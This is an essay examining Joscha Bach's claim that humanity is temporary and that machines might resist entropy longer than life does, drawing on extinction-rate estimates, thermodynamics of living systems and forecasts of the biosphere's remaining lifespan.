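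If species last five million years on average, humanity's chance of extinction in the next century drops to 1 in 50,000 and its chance of lasting another million years rises to 82 per cent. Bach's doubt that humanity will be around in a million years is reasonable on the first average, which gives a 63 per cent chance that he is right, but looks too gloomy on the second, which gives an 18 per cent chance.

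On either average, extinction this century is unlikely, and humanity has almost no chance of lasting 100 million years (about two in a billion, even on the longer average). So Bach can safely call humanity temporary, but this has little bearing on any period that people plan for.

### Humanity's survival so far

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoided choosing an average by starting from fossil evidence that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. They calculated how probable survival for that long would be at each possible rate of extinction from natural causes, including any that nobody has identified yet. At 1 in 14,000 a year, the probability would be about one in a million, so they treat higher rates as all but ruled out. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it would be one in ten, so they consider higher rates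 unlikely.

If the 315,000-year-old fossils from Morocco count as modern humans, these limits fall to about 1 in 23,000 and 1 in 137,000. For the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, a rate above 1 in 870,000 is unlikely.

These limits are upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it. A risk of 1 in 87,000 a year comes to about 1 in 870 per century, more than ten times the figure in the worked example, so humanity's own survival is compatible with much more natural danger than the fossil averages suggest. The limit based on the genus is far lower, about 1 in 8,700 per century. But several species of *Homo* died out during those two million years, so this limit reflects the survival of a line of descent through the genus rather than of a single species.

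Our survival so far is also biased evidence, because only species that have survived can study their own past. If humans needed 200,000 years to become capable of dating fossils, every species that reached our position would look back on 200,000 years of survival, even if nearly all species like it went extinct sooner. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias by adding a step between the origin of a species and its ability to investigate its own past.

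In the simplest of their four models, the step happens by chance, with the same probability every year, and the bias is small. Even if the step would normally take billions of years, the limits on the extinction rate rise by less than a factor of two, because in a very dangerous world the few species that reach the step reach it early, before something kills them. If species typically lasted 1,000 years and the step typically took a million, the species that reached it would have taken about 1,000 years, so their record of survival would be much shorter than ours.

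The bias becomes severe only if reaching the step early is practically impossible. In the most extreme model, the step takes a fixed time, so surviving that long is no evidence of safety. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this model because biological and cultural change nearly always involves chance. They also point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa by 164,000 years ago, whereas modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This is fair but indirect evidence against a fixed timetable, because making engravings is far from being able to date bones in a laboratory.

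They also checked their limits against the frequency of natural disasters. By one estimate, a volcano erupts more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material about once every 17,000 years. At that rate, humans must have lived through about a dozen such eruptions, so a typical one can't be very likely to wipe out humanity. The most severe eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

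### Gott's estimate from the Copernican principle

J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, used even less information. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), he estimated humanity's lifespan from its present age, assuming that whoever makes the estimate is a random intelligent observer. This assumption applies the Copernican principle, that one's location is unlikely to be special, to time as well as space.

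Gott (1997) recounts in *A grim reckoning* that he had the idea in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. The timing of his visit had nothing to do with the wall's construction or its eventual fall, so he reasoned that there was a 50 per cent chance he was visiting during the middle half of its existence. At the start of that middle half, the wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end it would be a third as long. He told a friend that the wall had a 50 per cent chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

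For 95 per cent confidence, the same reasoning gives a future between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. Gott took humanity to be 200,000 years old, so his range was 5,100 to 7.8 million more years. If humanity is 300,000 years old, the range is roughly 7,700 to 11.7 million years. Gott also tried the formula on 44 plays and musicals running in New York in 1993. By 1997, 36 had closed, all within his limits. This is a weak test, because the top of the range is about 1,500 times the bottom.

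The physicist Carlton Caves objected that Gott's rule ignores everything a person might know besides how long something has already lasted. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), he applied the rule to a woman on her fiftieth birthday and got a one-in-three chance that she would live past 150. He also applied it to an excited atom of a kind that takes 20 minutes to decay on average. If the atom has already lasted 15 minutes, the rule gives it a one-in-five chance of lasting another hour. The correct figure is about 5 per cent, however long the atom has lasted.

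The atom is the important example because a species with a constant hazard is also no more or less likely to die out as it ages. By Gott's rule, the chance that something's future will be at least *Y* times as long as its past is 1/(1 + *Y*). A species that is 300,000 years old would therefore have a 23 per cent chance of lasting another million years and about a 1 in 3,000 chance of dying out in the next century, compared with 37 per cent and 1 in 10,000 in the worked example. Gott's rule also implies that species get safer with age, which contradicts Van Valen's law.

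Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, explains where the reasoning goes wrong. If you know only that something is in progress, there is an even chance that it is in the first half of its existence. Once you learn its age, you should take what you already believed about how long such things last, rule out every lifespan shorter than that age and rescale the probabilities of the rest. The Copernican principle adds nothing to this. Caves would reserve Gott's rule for things with no identifiable timescale.

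Gott agrees that statistics are a better guide than his formula to a person's lifespan, but he recommends the formula for cases without such data, such as humanity, since "We know only one human race." The disagreement is therefore about whether the lifespans of other species are data about our own. Gott compares his result with how long mammal species and *Homo erectus* lasted, and is pleased that they match. If those durations are good enough to check his estimate, it is hard to see why they shouldn't replace it.

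He also asks "Why am I not an intelligent machine" in reply to people who expect such machines to secure a very long future. He argues that if a discovery made now guaranteed a billion more years of intelligent observers, nearly all of them would live after it, and being alive in the century of the discovery would be an extraordinary coincidence.

Gott counts only observers, so machines without awareness could last a billion years without making anyone's place in history surprising. But Bach hopes for aware machines, which Gott's reasoning makes improbable. This reasoning has the same weakness as the rest of the method, though. It relies on a person's place in history as strong evidence about the future, whatever engineers may find out about machines, and it assumes that a human might just as well have been an aware machine.

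### Which species to compare humans with

Anyone who estimates humanity's lifespan from other species has to choose which ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list several published extinction rates for mammals and primates, as well as typical durations for hominins. Their highest mammal rate is close to the background rate of two extinctions per 10,000 species per century in *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation*. The last two columns below give the results of the worked example's formula for each rate.

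| Comparison group | Average duration (million years) | Chance of extinction in a century | Chance of lasting another million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals, highest fossil estimate | 0.56 | 1 in 5,600 | 17% |
| Hominins, fossil dates as found | 0.9 | 1 in 8,900 | 33% |
| Hominins, corrected for missing fossils | 1.4 | 1 in 14,000 | 49% |
| Mammals since the dinosaurs, fossils | 2.5 | 1 in 25,000 | 67% |
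| Primates, DNA-based family trees | 2.8–4.6 | 1 in 28,000 to 1 in 46,000 | 70–80% |
| Mammals, DNA-based family trees | 43 | 1 in 430,000 | 98% |

The published figures for hominins are medians, 620,000 years before correction and 970,000 after, which the table converts to averages by assuming a constant risk of extinction. Critics dispute the method behind the DNA-based rates, and the average of 43 million years for mammal species is far longer than any fossil estimate. Even without that row, humanity's chance of lasting another million years ranges from 17 to 80 per cent, depending on the comparison.

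Large mammals would be a sensible group, since humans are fairly large and breed slowly, but the fossil studies disagree about whether size affects how long a species lasts. Hominins resemble humans most, but there are few of them and their dates are poor. van Holstein and Foley (2024), in *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins*, estimated when each species arose and died out, using two models of how fossils survive. The differences between those dates give these durations:

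| Species | Duration from fossil dates (million years) | Duration corrected for missing fossils (million years) |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo erectus* | 1.78 | 2.11–2.33 |
| *Homo habilis* | 0.70 | 1.31–1.71 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 0.60 | 1.24–1.31 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 0.04 | 1.10–1.15 |
| *Homo rudolfensis* | no figure | 0.75–1.05 |
| *Homo neanderthalensis* | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| *Homo sapiens* (so far) | 0.20 | 0.32–0.33 |

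After correction, the six extinct species lasted 1.2 to 1.4 million years on average, and *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly a quarter of that time. But if the risk of extinction does not change with a species' age, this does not mean it has three quarters left. The corrections are also very large. They raise the estimated duration of *Homo floresiensis*, a small species from Indonesia, from 40,000 years to more than a million, and the estimated date of the Neanderthals' origin ranges from about 0.4 to 1.3 million years ago.

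Why these species died out matters as much as when. In most animals, the extinction rate either doesn't depend on the number of related species or rises as more of them compete. Van Holstein and Foley found that in *Homo* the rate was higher when there were fewer species, a pattern they had not seen reported for any other group. They suggest that new human species with better tools or ways of life may have replaced several older ones at about the same time. *Homo erectus* may have done this to earlier *Homo*, and *Homo sapiens* to the Neanderthals and their contemporaries. They can't rule out the simpler explanation that changes in climate killed several species at once.

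If hominin species died out because other hominins replaced them, how long they lasted is a poor guide to natural risk today. *Homo sapiens* has no other human species left to compete with, so it can't be replaced by one, as the Neanderthals may have been. A successor intelligence would be a roughly similar competitor, but that danger would come from human technology, not from the ordinary turnover of species.

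### Technology changes the risk in both directions

Humans have several advantages over a typical mammal, including a large range, a large population and a varied diet, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention. However, long generations and large bodies sometimes go with higher extinction risk. Žliobaitė found only a weak link between range and duration, but few fossil mammals lived on nearly every continent, and none could store food or treat disease.

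Technology also lets humans see some dangers coming. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, report that astronomers have worked out the paths of 95 per cent of asteroids more than a kilometre across. On that basis, the chance that one of that size will hit Earth in the coming century is about 1 in 120,000, and not every such impact would kill everyone.

Humanity's 200,000 years of survival are no reassurance about dangers that no earlier species faced. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If just one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times their loosest limit. Old dangers can also become worse in new conditions, for instance if a government mistakes a small asteroid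 impact for a nuclear attack. Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophes, has criticised the low limit based on the genus *Homo* for leaving out how natural threats might interact with the fragile systems that modern civilisation depends on.

For some new dangers, there are only expert judgements, which nobody can check against a track record. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate by Toby Ord, one of the researchers behind the survival limits, that the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen could be as high as 1 in 30 this century. Other specialists call that risk extremely low. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. Ord's figure is more than 300 times the 1 in 10,000 from the worked example, so even if it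 is ten times too high, species turnover contributes very little to the risk this century.

The American palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson is credited with a more general worry, that human-type intelligence may harm survival in the long run. This is possible in principle, because natural selection favours whatever helps individuals leave offspring now, even if it ruins their distant descendants. A study of living mammals gives the idea little support. One of its researchers told Inside Science that larger brains "have become a burden for mammals", but another called humans the best example of a species that benefits from a large brain. An outside expert told Inside Science that most of the threatened species suffer from exploitation and habitat loss, from which cleverness can't save them. The danger to other clever mammals therefore comes largely from people. Humans have had weapons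 that could conceivably destroy them for less than a century, which is far too short a time to test Simpson's idea.

Bach worries about ecological overshoot, in which a population grows beyond what its surroundings can support for long. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he describes humanity as running over a cliff, which he connects with the Club of Rome and the limits to growth. In his account, the danger comes from delay. The consequences of an action may appear generations later and keep getting worse after people stop, so by the time they react, they can no longer go back gradually.

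Such delay makes a crash more likely, but a crash need not kill everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins conclude that pollution, soil erosion and resource depletion could leave civilisation much less resilient, but that a direct path from there to extinction looks implausible. On climate change, they report that some scholars consider the direct risk of extinction very low, while others think researchers have neglected the worst cases. The argument from overshoot is also separate from the argument from species turnover. A species that depended on a finite stock of fuel would be in trouble when the fuel ran out, even if every other species lived for ever.

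### Dying out and evolving into something else

All these calculations treat the end of a species as one kind of event, but a species in the fossil record can end either by extinction or by pseudoextinction, in which its lineage continues under a new name. Suppose species last a million years on average and half of all endings are extinctions. A lineage's chance of dying out is then one in two million per year. Humanity's lineage would have a 61 per cent chance of surviving the next million years, with a 37 per cent chance of still being *Homo sapiens* and a 24 per cent chance of having become another species. The figure of half is only illustrative, since nobody knows the true proportion for hominins.

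A species can also leave descendants and still die out. Researchers have often considered *Homo heidelbergensis* the ancestor of the Neanderthals, but by van Holstein and Foley's dates the two overlapped for more than half a million years. If it was their ancestor, one branch must have split off and become the Neanderthals while the rest carried on and died out later.

Evolution into a new species is also too slow to be a danger in the next hundred years, unless people cause it. The 1 in 10,000 from the worked example is therefore somewhat too high as a natural risk of dying out this century, because it includes the chance of evolving into a new species. Over a million years, such change is quite likely. It would make humanity temporary, as Bach says, but it would not leave a vacancy for machines to fill, because humanity's descendants would still be there.

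## In what sense does life resist entropy?

Bach would judge humanity's successors, whether descendants or machines, by how long they resist entropy. The idea that living things resist entropy goes back to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who gave it a fairly exact meaning. Later writers have used much the same physics to argue nearly the opposite, that life arose because it makes entropy rise faster.

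### Feeding on negative entropy

In *What is Life*, Schrödinger (1944) counted a piece of matter as alive if it goes on "doing something", such as moving or exchanging material with its surroundings, for much longer than lifeless matter would. Friction brings most lifeless things to a standstill quickly, but a few take longer. If a glass of sugar solution and a glass of pure water stand in a sealed box, the water gradually evaporates and condenses on the solution, until the sugar has spread through all the liquid in the box. Schrödinger set this case aside because nobody would mistake it for life.

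Everything an organism does produces entropy, and if all of it stayed inside, the organism would soon reach equilibrium, the state in which nothing more happens. Schrödinger's explanation was that organisms avoid this by feeding on "negative entropy". He started from Boltzmann's formula, in which entropy is *k* log *D*, where *k* is a constant and *D* measures disorder. Negative entropy is then *k* log (1/*D*), and he read 1/*D* as a measure of order. In his account, an organism takes in order and gives off disorder. An adult whose weight is steady gives off as much energy as she eats, and about as many atoms. She still needs food because bread and oxygen arrive in a state that can do work, while carbon dioxide, water and body heat leave in a state that mostly can't.

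Some physicists disliked Schrödinger's phrase "negative entropy". *What is Controlling Life* (Gnaiger, 1994) reproduces his reply that he would have written about free energy if his readers were all physicists, but he thought the term sounded too much like "energy" for the average reader to notice the contrast. In those terms, organisms live on free energy and get rid of entropy.

None of this breaks the second law of thermodynamics, which rules out a fall in entropy only for isolated systems. A refrigerator, for example, might use 100 watts of electricity to pump 200 watts of heat out of a compartment at 277 kelvin (4 °C) into a kitchen at 295 kelvin (22 °C). When heat flows at a steady temperature, the entropy it carries is the heat divided by the temperature, so the compartment loses 200/277, or 0.72, joules per kelvin every second. The kitchen receives the pumped heat plus the 100 watts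 of electricity, which also end up as heat, and gains 300/295, or 1.02, joules per kelvin every second. The compartment's entropy falls, but total entropy rises by about 0.3 joules per kelvin every second.

### Room for evolution

The same calculation works for Earth. Averaged over day and night and over the whole globe, each square metre absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight and gives off about 240 watts of heat to space. Sunlight comes from a surface at about 5,800 kelvin, so each second it brings in 240/5,800, or about 0.04, joules per kelvin of entropy. The heat leaves at about 255 kelvin, so it carries away 240/255, or about 0.94. Each square metre therefore exports about 0.90 joules per kelvin more entropy than it receives each second, and the whole planet exports about 460 trillion more. For every particle of light that arrives, roughly twenty leave, each with about a twentieth of the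 energy.

Creationists have long argued that evolution breaks the second law of thermodynamics by turning simple organisms into complex ones. Styer (2008), in *Entropy and Evolution*, estimated how much evolution would lower entropy, in a calculation set out in The Panda's Thumb's *Entropy and evolution* (2008). He supposed that 10³² organisms are evolving at once and that each is 1,000 times more improbable than its ancestor of a century ago, meaning that a thousandth as many microscopic arrangements fit it. Evolution would then lower entropy by 302 joules per kelvin each second, while 420 trillion joules per kelvin flow through the planet each second. The figure of 302 seems to be too high, because multiplying Boltzmann's constant by the natural logarithm of 1,000 and the number of organisms, then dividing by the seconds in a century, gives about 3. Dividing by the seconds in a year gives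 302. The smaller figure strengthens Styer's conclusion that evolution is compatible with the second law.

Bunn (2009), in *Evolution and the second law of thermodynamics*, agreed with the conclusion but thought the factor of 1,000 was far too small. To assemble one protein, a cell must fix about 300 free-floating amino acids in place. By Bunn's deliberately low estimate, this reduces the number of possible arrangements by a factor of 10²⁹⁹. An *E. coli* bacterium contains about four million proteins. Even if evolution had taken four billion years to produce one such bacterium, the factor would have had to be 10²⁵ per century.

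So Bunn redid the calculation without any such guess. He imagined a dead Earth on which every atom now in a living thing floats in the air as simple gas. He counted the full entropy of that gas and assumed that living matter has none, which overestimates how much entropy life has shed. The difference came to about 10⁴⁴ in units of *k*. Sunlight striking Earth generates 3 × 10³⁷ of those units every second, enough to offset the reduction for everything alive today in five or six weeks. Bunn conservatively puts the time at less than a year.

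These totals leave out how Earth itself can lose entropy. Klauber (2009), in *Evolution and Earth's Entropy*, attributes this loss to the temperature difference between day and night. Earth takes in heat by day, when the ground is warmer, and releases about the same amount by night, when it is cooler. The same amount of heat carries more entropy at a lower temperature, so more entropy leaves than arrives. For a difference of 5 °C, Klauber puts the loss at about 2 per cent of the entropy flowing through the planet. Processes on Earth that produce entropy offset nearly all of this loss, but the remainder is enough for life.

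*Can entropy be defined for, and the Second Law applied to living systems?* (2017) rejects the exercise, calling the identification of entropy with disorder unfounded and denying that evolution has any relationship with the rise of entropy. The objection is fair against anyone who equates "complexity" with low entropy. It is weaker against Bunn, who assigns an organism the lowest possible entropy and so never has to calculate it. Styer (2015), in *Remarks on Granville Sewell's treatment of "Entropy and Evolution"*, points out that even Sewell, who wrote an essay against Styer's earlier paper, accepts that the known law does not prohibit evolution.

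Permission is a weak thing, though. Mars has a large entropy budget too, and as far as anyone knows nothing lives there.

### Life as a producer of entropy

In 1994 the ecologists Eric Schneider and James Kay published "Life as a manifestation of the second law of thermodynamics", which reverses Schrödinger's picture. They argued that when a difference in temperature or chemical make-up is steep enough, organised structures tend to form that reduce it faster. If you heat a thin layer of oil gently from below, heat moves upwards by conduction, passing from molecule to molecule. If you heat it more strongly, the oil starts to circulate in regular cells, which carry more heat than conduction alone could. Schneider and Kay thought that living things do something similar with sunlight. They cited measurements from aircraft in which old forest was cooler than cleared ground, as one would expect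 if the forest degraded sunlight more thoroughly.

Both descriptions can be true, because Schrödinger was describing the organism and Schneider and Kay were describing its surroundings. An oak keeps itself in order, but in doing so it evaporates water and warms the air, which raises the entropy of its surroundings by more than the oak's own entropy would otherwise have risen.

A bolder idea is the principle of maximum entropy production, according to which a system with energy flowing through it settles into whichever state produces entropy fastest. Some climate models based on it give decent results, but it is not an established law. The second law determines the direction of change but not its speed. For example, a lump of coal surrounded by air could release plenty of free energy by burning, but it can sit in a cellar for centuries without doing so.

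A planet also doesn't need life to produce entropy quickly. The Moon reflects only about an eighth of the sunlight that reaches it, and Earth about three tenths. If Earth were as dark as the Moon, each square metre would absorb about 300 watts and radiate at about 270 kelvin, and its net export of entropy would be 1.06 watts per kelvin instead of 0.90. Bare dark rock would therefore export over a sixth more entropy than the living Earth does. Earth owes its brightness more to clouds than to organisms, so the comparison doesn't measure what life contributes, but it is a difficulty for the view that life exists to use up sunlight.

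### What England's inequality proves

Jeremy England (2013), then a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked in *Statistical physics of self-replication* how much entropy a thing must produce to copy itself. He started from the known rule that the more likely a molecular event is compared with its exact reverse, the more heat it gives off. He extended the rule to whole classes of arrangements, such as "one bacterium in broth" and "two bacteria in broth". If the step from one bacterium to two is *R* times as likely as the step back, it must produce entropy of at least ln *R*, in units of *k*.

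Now take a replicator that makes copies of itself at a rate *g*, while each copy falls back into the ingredients it came from at a rate δ. The entropy produced per copy, Δ*s*, then has a minimum:

Δ*s* ≥ ln (*g*/δ)

England applied this to a laboratory RNA molecule that copies itself in about an hour and takes about four years to break. By his estimate, it must give off at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and experiments suggest it gives off about 10. DNA lasts about 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 16. That is more than the RNA reaction gives off, so a DNA molecule could not copy itself by the same reaction at the same speed.

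England estimated the minuscule chance that a new *E. coli* cell would fall apart into its food, and concluded that a dividing bacterium gives off less than six times the minimum heat. In an earlier version of the paper, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012), his figure was less than three times the minimum. He had modelled the disintegration differently, so the figure is sensitive to the choice of model.

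The inequality sets a minimum on the entropy produced by copying. It does not show that matter tends to form replicators, or that the replicator that produces the most entropy will outcompete the others. England does say that a replicator that gives off more heat has the potential to grow faster. But under his formula, a replicator that decays more readily also has that potential, even if it produces no more entropy per copy. For a fixed Δ*s*, the maximum net growth rate is δ(e^Δ*s* − 1), so doubling the decay rate δ doubles that maximum.

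In *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015), the mathematical physicist David Ruelle rederived England's relation using different assumptions about the underlying motion, and judged the physical ideas serious. The problem lies in applying the general theorem to growth and decay. *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (Kolchinsky, 2024) argues that no replicator can both multiply and fall back into its ingredients at constant rates per copy. A replicator is a catalyst for its own formation, and a catalyst speeds up both a reaction and its reverse. If a copy readily fell back into its ingredients without another copy's help, the ingredients would readily form a copy without help too, and copying would be unnecessary.

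Real replicators usually decay into waste rather than by reversing the steps of replication. England knew this and used the rate of decay into waste in place of the rate of reversal, assuming that reversal would be slower. That assumption can be wrong for RNA. Kolchinsky cites experiments in which reversal took about a minute per unit of the chain, compared with roughly four years for breakage by water.

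The inequality holds for *E. coli* but barely constrains it. About one cell in 2,000 dies per generation, which gives a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy for each new cell. England estimates that the bacterium produces about 330 billion units, more than 40 billion times the minimum. Kolchinsky does not dispute the general theorem, which relates how irreversible a process is to the entropy it produces. As England notes, that theorem also applies to computers, so it is not specific to living things.

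### The accelerationists' version

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement for faster technological growth. A pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos announced it on Twitter in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Two months later, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) offered a physical basis for it in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They trace the origin of life to "dissipative adaptation", Jeremy England's idea about how matter reorganises itself when energy flows through it. They also describe a "will of the universe", a thermodynamic bias towards greater and smarter civilisations that find more free energy and convert it into "utility", and they urge people to embrace this bias.

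A forum essay, *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, traces this supposed bias to "Statistical Physics of Adaptation", a later paper that England wrote with two colleagues about matter continually driven by an outside force. How likely the matter is to end up in a given arrangement depends partly on how much work it absorbs and dissipates on the way, and partly on how easily it can get there and back. This is weak support for a bias towards smarter civilisations.

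Even if the bias were real, it would give nobody a reason to help it along, just as gravity gives nobody a reason to fall. "Utility" isn't a thermodynamic quantity. A fire uses up the free energy in a library faster than its readers ever will, so an accelerationist who prefers the library needs some other reason for that preference. Schrödinger's description doesn't supply goals either, since it explains how an oak stays in order but not whether anyone should water it.

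Bach uses similar language. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he calls the movement's position very beautiful but suspects it is wrong. He sees it as a bet that many competing AIs will keep one another in check, but he thinks AIs that can run on any hardware would more naturally merge into one.

### Hurricanes, refrigerators and data centres

Living things are one kind of dissipative structure, which keeps its form only while free energy flows through it and is dissipated. Lineweaver and Egan (2008), in *Life, gravity and the second law of thermodynamics*, treat life this way and trace its free energy back to gravity, which pulled together the gas that became the Sun. A hurricane is another dissipative structure. It takes up heat from a warm sea and releases it in the cold air high above. It can hold its shape for a week or more while the air inside it keeps changing, so it largely meets Schrödinger's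 test of "doing something" for surprisingly long.

But a hurricane contains no record of how to make another hurricane. A bacterium carries DNA, which it copies when it divides, so if a mutation makes it better at digesting sugar, its descendants can inherit that ability. If one hurricane happened to take a more durable shape, that shape would disappear when the storm broke up over land.

A refrigerator's design is kept in a factory, and a worn door seal stays worn until somebody replaces it. Data centres are the hardest of these cases. They take in free energy as electricity, get rid of entropy as waste heat, and store far more information than any genome, possibly including the designs of their own chips. But they don't currently repair themselves. Technicians replace failed drives, and factories elsewhere make the new ones. Some philosophers treat the broader capacity to make one's own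 parts, called self-production, as the mark of life. Thermodynamics allows machines that repair themselves, and building them is an engineering problem.

People also create order that outlasts them. Klauber's examples are stone cathedrals and societies that grew out of clans, though he admits that with societies he may be confusing the metaphor of order with the definition of entropy. A data centre that kept running after its builders died would resemble a cathedral, except that it would need a constant supply of power to stay as it was.

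### Information that does something

Entropy is a poor measure of what makes a record valuable. A human genome has about 3.2 billion letters, each of which can be any of four, so it can hold 6.4 billion bits. In thermodynamic terms, that equals the entropy gained when about seven millionths of a billionth of a gram of water evaporates, which is less than a hundredth of the mass of a bacterium. Shuffling the letters into nonsense would hardly change the molecule's entropy, but no one could grow from the result.

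Functional information is an attempt to measure the difference. To calculate it, you choose a function, work out what fraction of all possible arrangements perform it at least as well as the one you are measuring, and take the negative base-2 logarithm of that fraction. If one code in 10,000 opens a bicycle lock, that code has 13.3 bits of functional information. If the lock is so worn that 100 codes open it, each has only 6.6 bits.

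In "On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems" (2023), Michael Wong, Robert Hazen and colleagues proposed a law of nature based on this measure. They claim that a system's functional information will increase if many different configurations of it undergo selection for some function. They intend the law to cover minerals and stars as well as organisms. They distinguish between things that persist by staying unchanged, persist by staying active, or generate novelty. Rough examples are a diamond, a hurricane and a bacterium, respectively. The scheme suits Bach's argument better than entropy does, because it is about more than endurance and does not require anything to be made of cells.

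Critics object that nobody can calculate functional information for anything as complicated as a cell, because that would require listing and testing all the possible arrangements. The value also depends on which function you pick. A mutation that helps a virus spread, for example, is a gain in function for the virus but a loss for the patient. Under the law, functional information increases only if selection favors the function in question. When that selection stops, functional information can fall again, as it did in the cave fish that lost their eyes.

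### Lasting long and building fast

The argument about machine successors works only if "resisting entropy" means more than exporting it, since a hurricane also exports entropy. It has to mean something like using free energy to maintain, repair and add to an organised system that does things. Machines could in principle fit that description. But the argument then depends mostly on what "does things" means, and someone has to decide which things are worth doing, and for whom.

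Persisting and building can also conflict. Bach's example is cancer, which he describes on the Lex Fridman Podcast as playing a shorter game than the body it lives in. A tumour multiplies faster than healthy tissue and usually dies with the patient. Bach wants agents that play the longest possible game, while Jezos and bayeslord want growth on grander and grander scales. A fixed store of free energy that could run a modest civilisation for a million years would last only a thousand years if the civilisation used it a thousand times as fast. A fast-growing civilisation might find new stores sooner and so outlast a cautious one, but it might also run out before it found any. The second law doesn't determine how much of that risk is worth taking.

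## Could machine intelligence keep life going for longer than organisms can?

Few species last ten million years, but life has existed on Earth for more than three and a half billion, so species turnover does not threaten life as a whole. If machines are to resist entropy for longer than organisms, as Bach expects, something else must end organic life first, as the ageing of the Sun would.

### How long the biosphere has left

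As hydrogen in the Sun's core turns into helium, the core contracts and fusion speeds up, so the Sun slowly brightens. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) uses a formula in which sunlight *t* billion years from now is 1/(1 − 0.38*t*/4.55) times as strong as today. By this formula, sunlight will be about 9 per cent stronger in one billion years and 20 per cent stronger in two.

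Plants may run out of carbon dioxide before they overheat. Rain dissolves carbon dioxide from the air and reacts with silicate rocks, and rivers carry the products to the sea, where shell-building creatures turn them into carbonate. Volcanoes eventually return the carbon to the air. In a warmer climate the rocks weather faster, so more carbon dioxide leaves the air and the greenhouse effect weakens. Over hundreds of thousands of years this works as a thermostat, but it cools the planet by removing the carbon dioxide that plants need. By the usual estimate, most plants need about 150 parts per million. A minority, including maize and sugar cane, concentrate the gas inside their leaves (C4 photosynthesis) and can manage on about 10.

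Lovelock and Whitfield assumed that the biosphere would end when carbon dioxide fell below 150 parts per million, which gave it only another 100 million years. A decade later, *The life span of the biosphere revisited* (Caldeira and Kasting, 1992) allowed for C4 plants and estimated 0.9 billion years if lack of carbon dioxide is the limit, or 1.5 billion if heat is.

Most later estimates stayed near one billion years until Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, questioned the thermostat, citing recent data that suggest weathering responds only weakly to temperature. If so, carbon dioxide would fall more slowly, and for a time rise again, so land plants would survive until heat killed them in 1.6 to 1.86 billion years. The earlier date uses the traditional temperature limit for plants of 50 °C, and the later date assumes they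 can live at 65 °C. The evidence for the higher limit is a grass from hot volcanic ground that can stay healthy for weeks while spending ten hours a day at 65 °C, but only if its roots host a fungus infected with a virus. A single grass that needs both a fungus and a virus is weak evidence for a global limit. Graham and colleagues also tried strongly temperature-dependent weathering, and across all their settings the lifespan ranged from 0.5 to 1.86 billion years.

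Haqq-Misra and Wolf point out that many of the earlier studies use the same simple climate model or models related to it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They ran 29 simulations with a three-dimensional model, which warmed less than the simple ones as sunlight increased. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) adds the weathering of seabed rock, which could make life end sooner, and still finds that life is likely to last at least another billion years.

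Animals also need oxygen. Ozaki and Reinhard (2021), in *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, ran a model of the planet's chemistry about 400,000 times from 600 million years ago to the present. They kept the 4,787 runs that ended with something like today's Earth and continued them into the future. On average, oxygen stayed above 10 per cent of its present level for 1.05 billion years and above 1 per cent for 1.08 billion, so the collapse is quick once it starts. Their model assumes that carbon dioxide falls steadily, which Graham and colleagues dispute, so the date for oxygen may be too early as well.

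| Estimate | What ends | Billions of years from now |
|---|---|---|
| Lovelock and Whitfield | Most plants, for lack of carbon dioxide | 0.1 |
| Caldeira and Kasting | C4 plants, for lack of carbon dioxide or from heat | 0.9–1.5 |
| Ozaki and Reinhard | Oxygen above 1% of today's level | 1.08 ± 0.14 |
| Haqq-Misra and Wolf, strong weathering | Plants, for lack of carbon dioxide | 1.35–1.84 |
| Graham and colleagues | Land plants, from heat | 1.6–1.86 |
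| Haqq-Misra and Wolf, weak weathering | Land plants, from heat | 1.68–1.87 |

Some microbes might survive near the poles and on mountains for another 2.8 billion years. It is also uncertain when the oceans will be lost. In one three-dimensional model, a runaway greenhouse that would boil them away starts about 1.1 billion years from now, and in another it starts in about 2.2 billion years.

If each mammal species lasts 2.5 million years, 400 could succeed one another in a billion years. So organisms can probably keep life going for the next few hundred million years without machines, which would contribute only after that.

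### Shading the Earth, moving it or leaving it

Machine intelligence could help most directly by keeping the planet cool. To cancel the extra sunlight a billion years from now, a shade in space would have to block about 8 per cent of what reaches Earth. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of about 128 million square kilometres, so the shade would need an area of more than 10 million square kilometres, larger than Canada. Machines could also move the planet farther from the Sun. Sunlight weakens with the square of the distance, so an orbit 9.5 per cent wider would make up for a Sun 20 per cent brighter. Haqq-Misra and Wolf mention both ideas and a third, removing matter from the Sun so that it burns more slowly. All three are far beyond present engineering.

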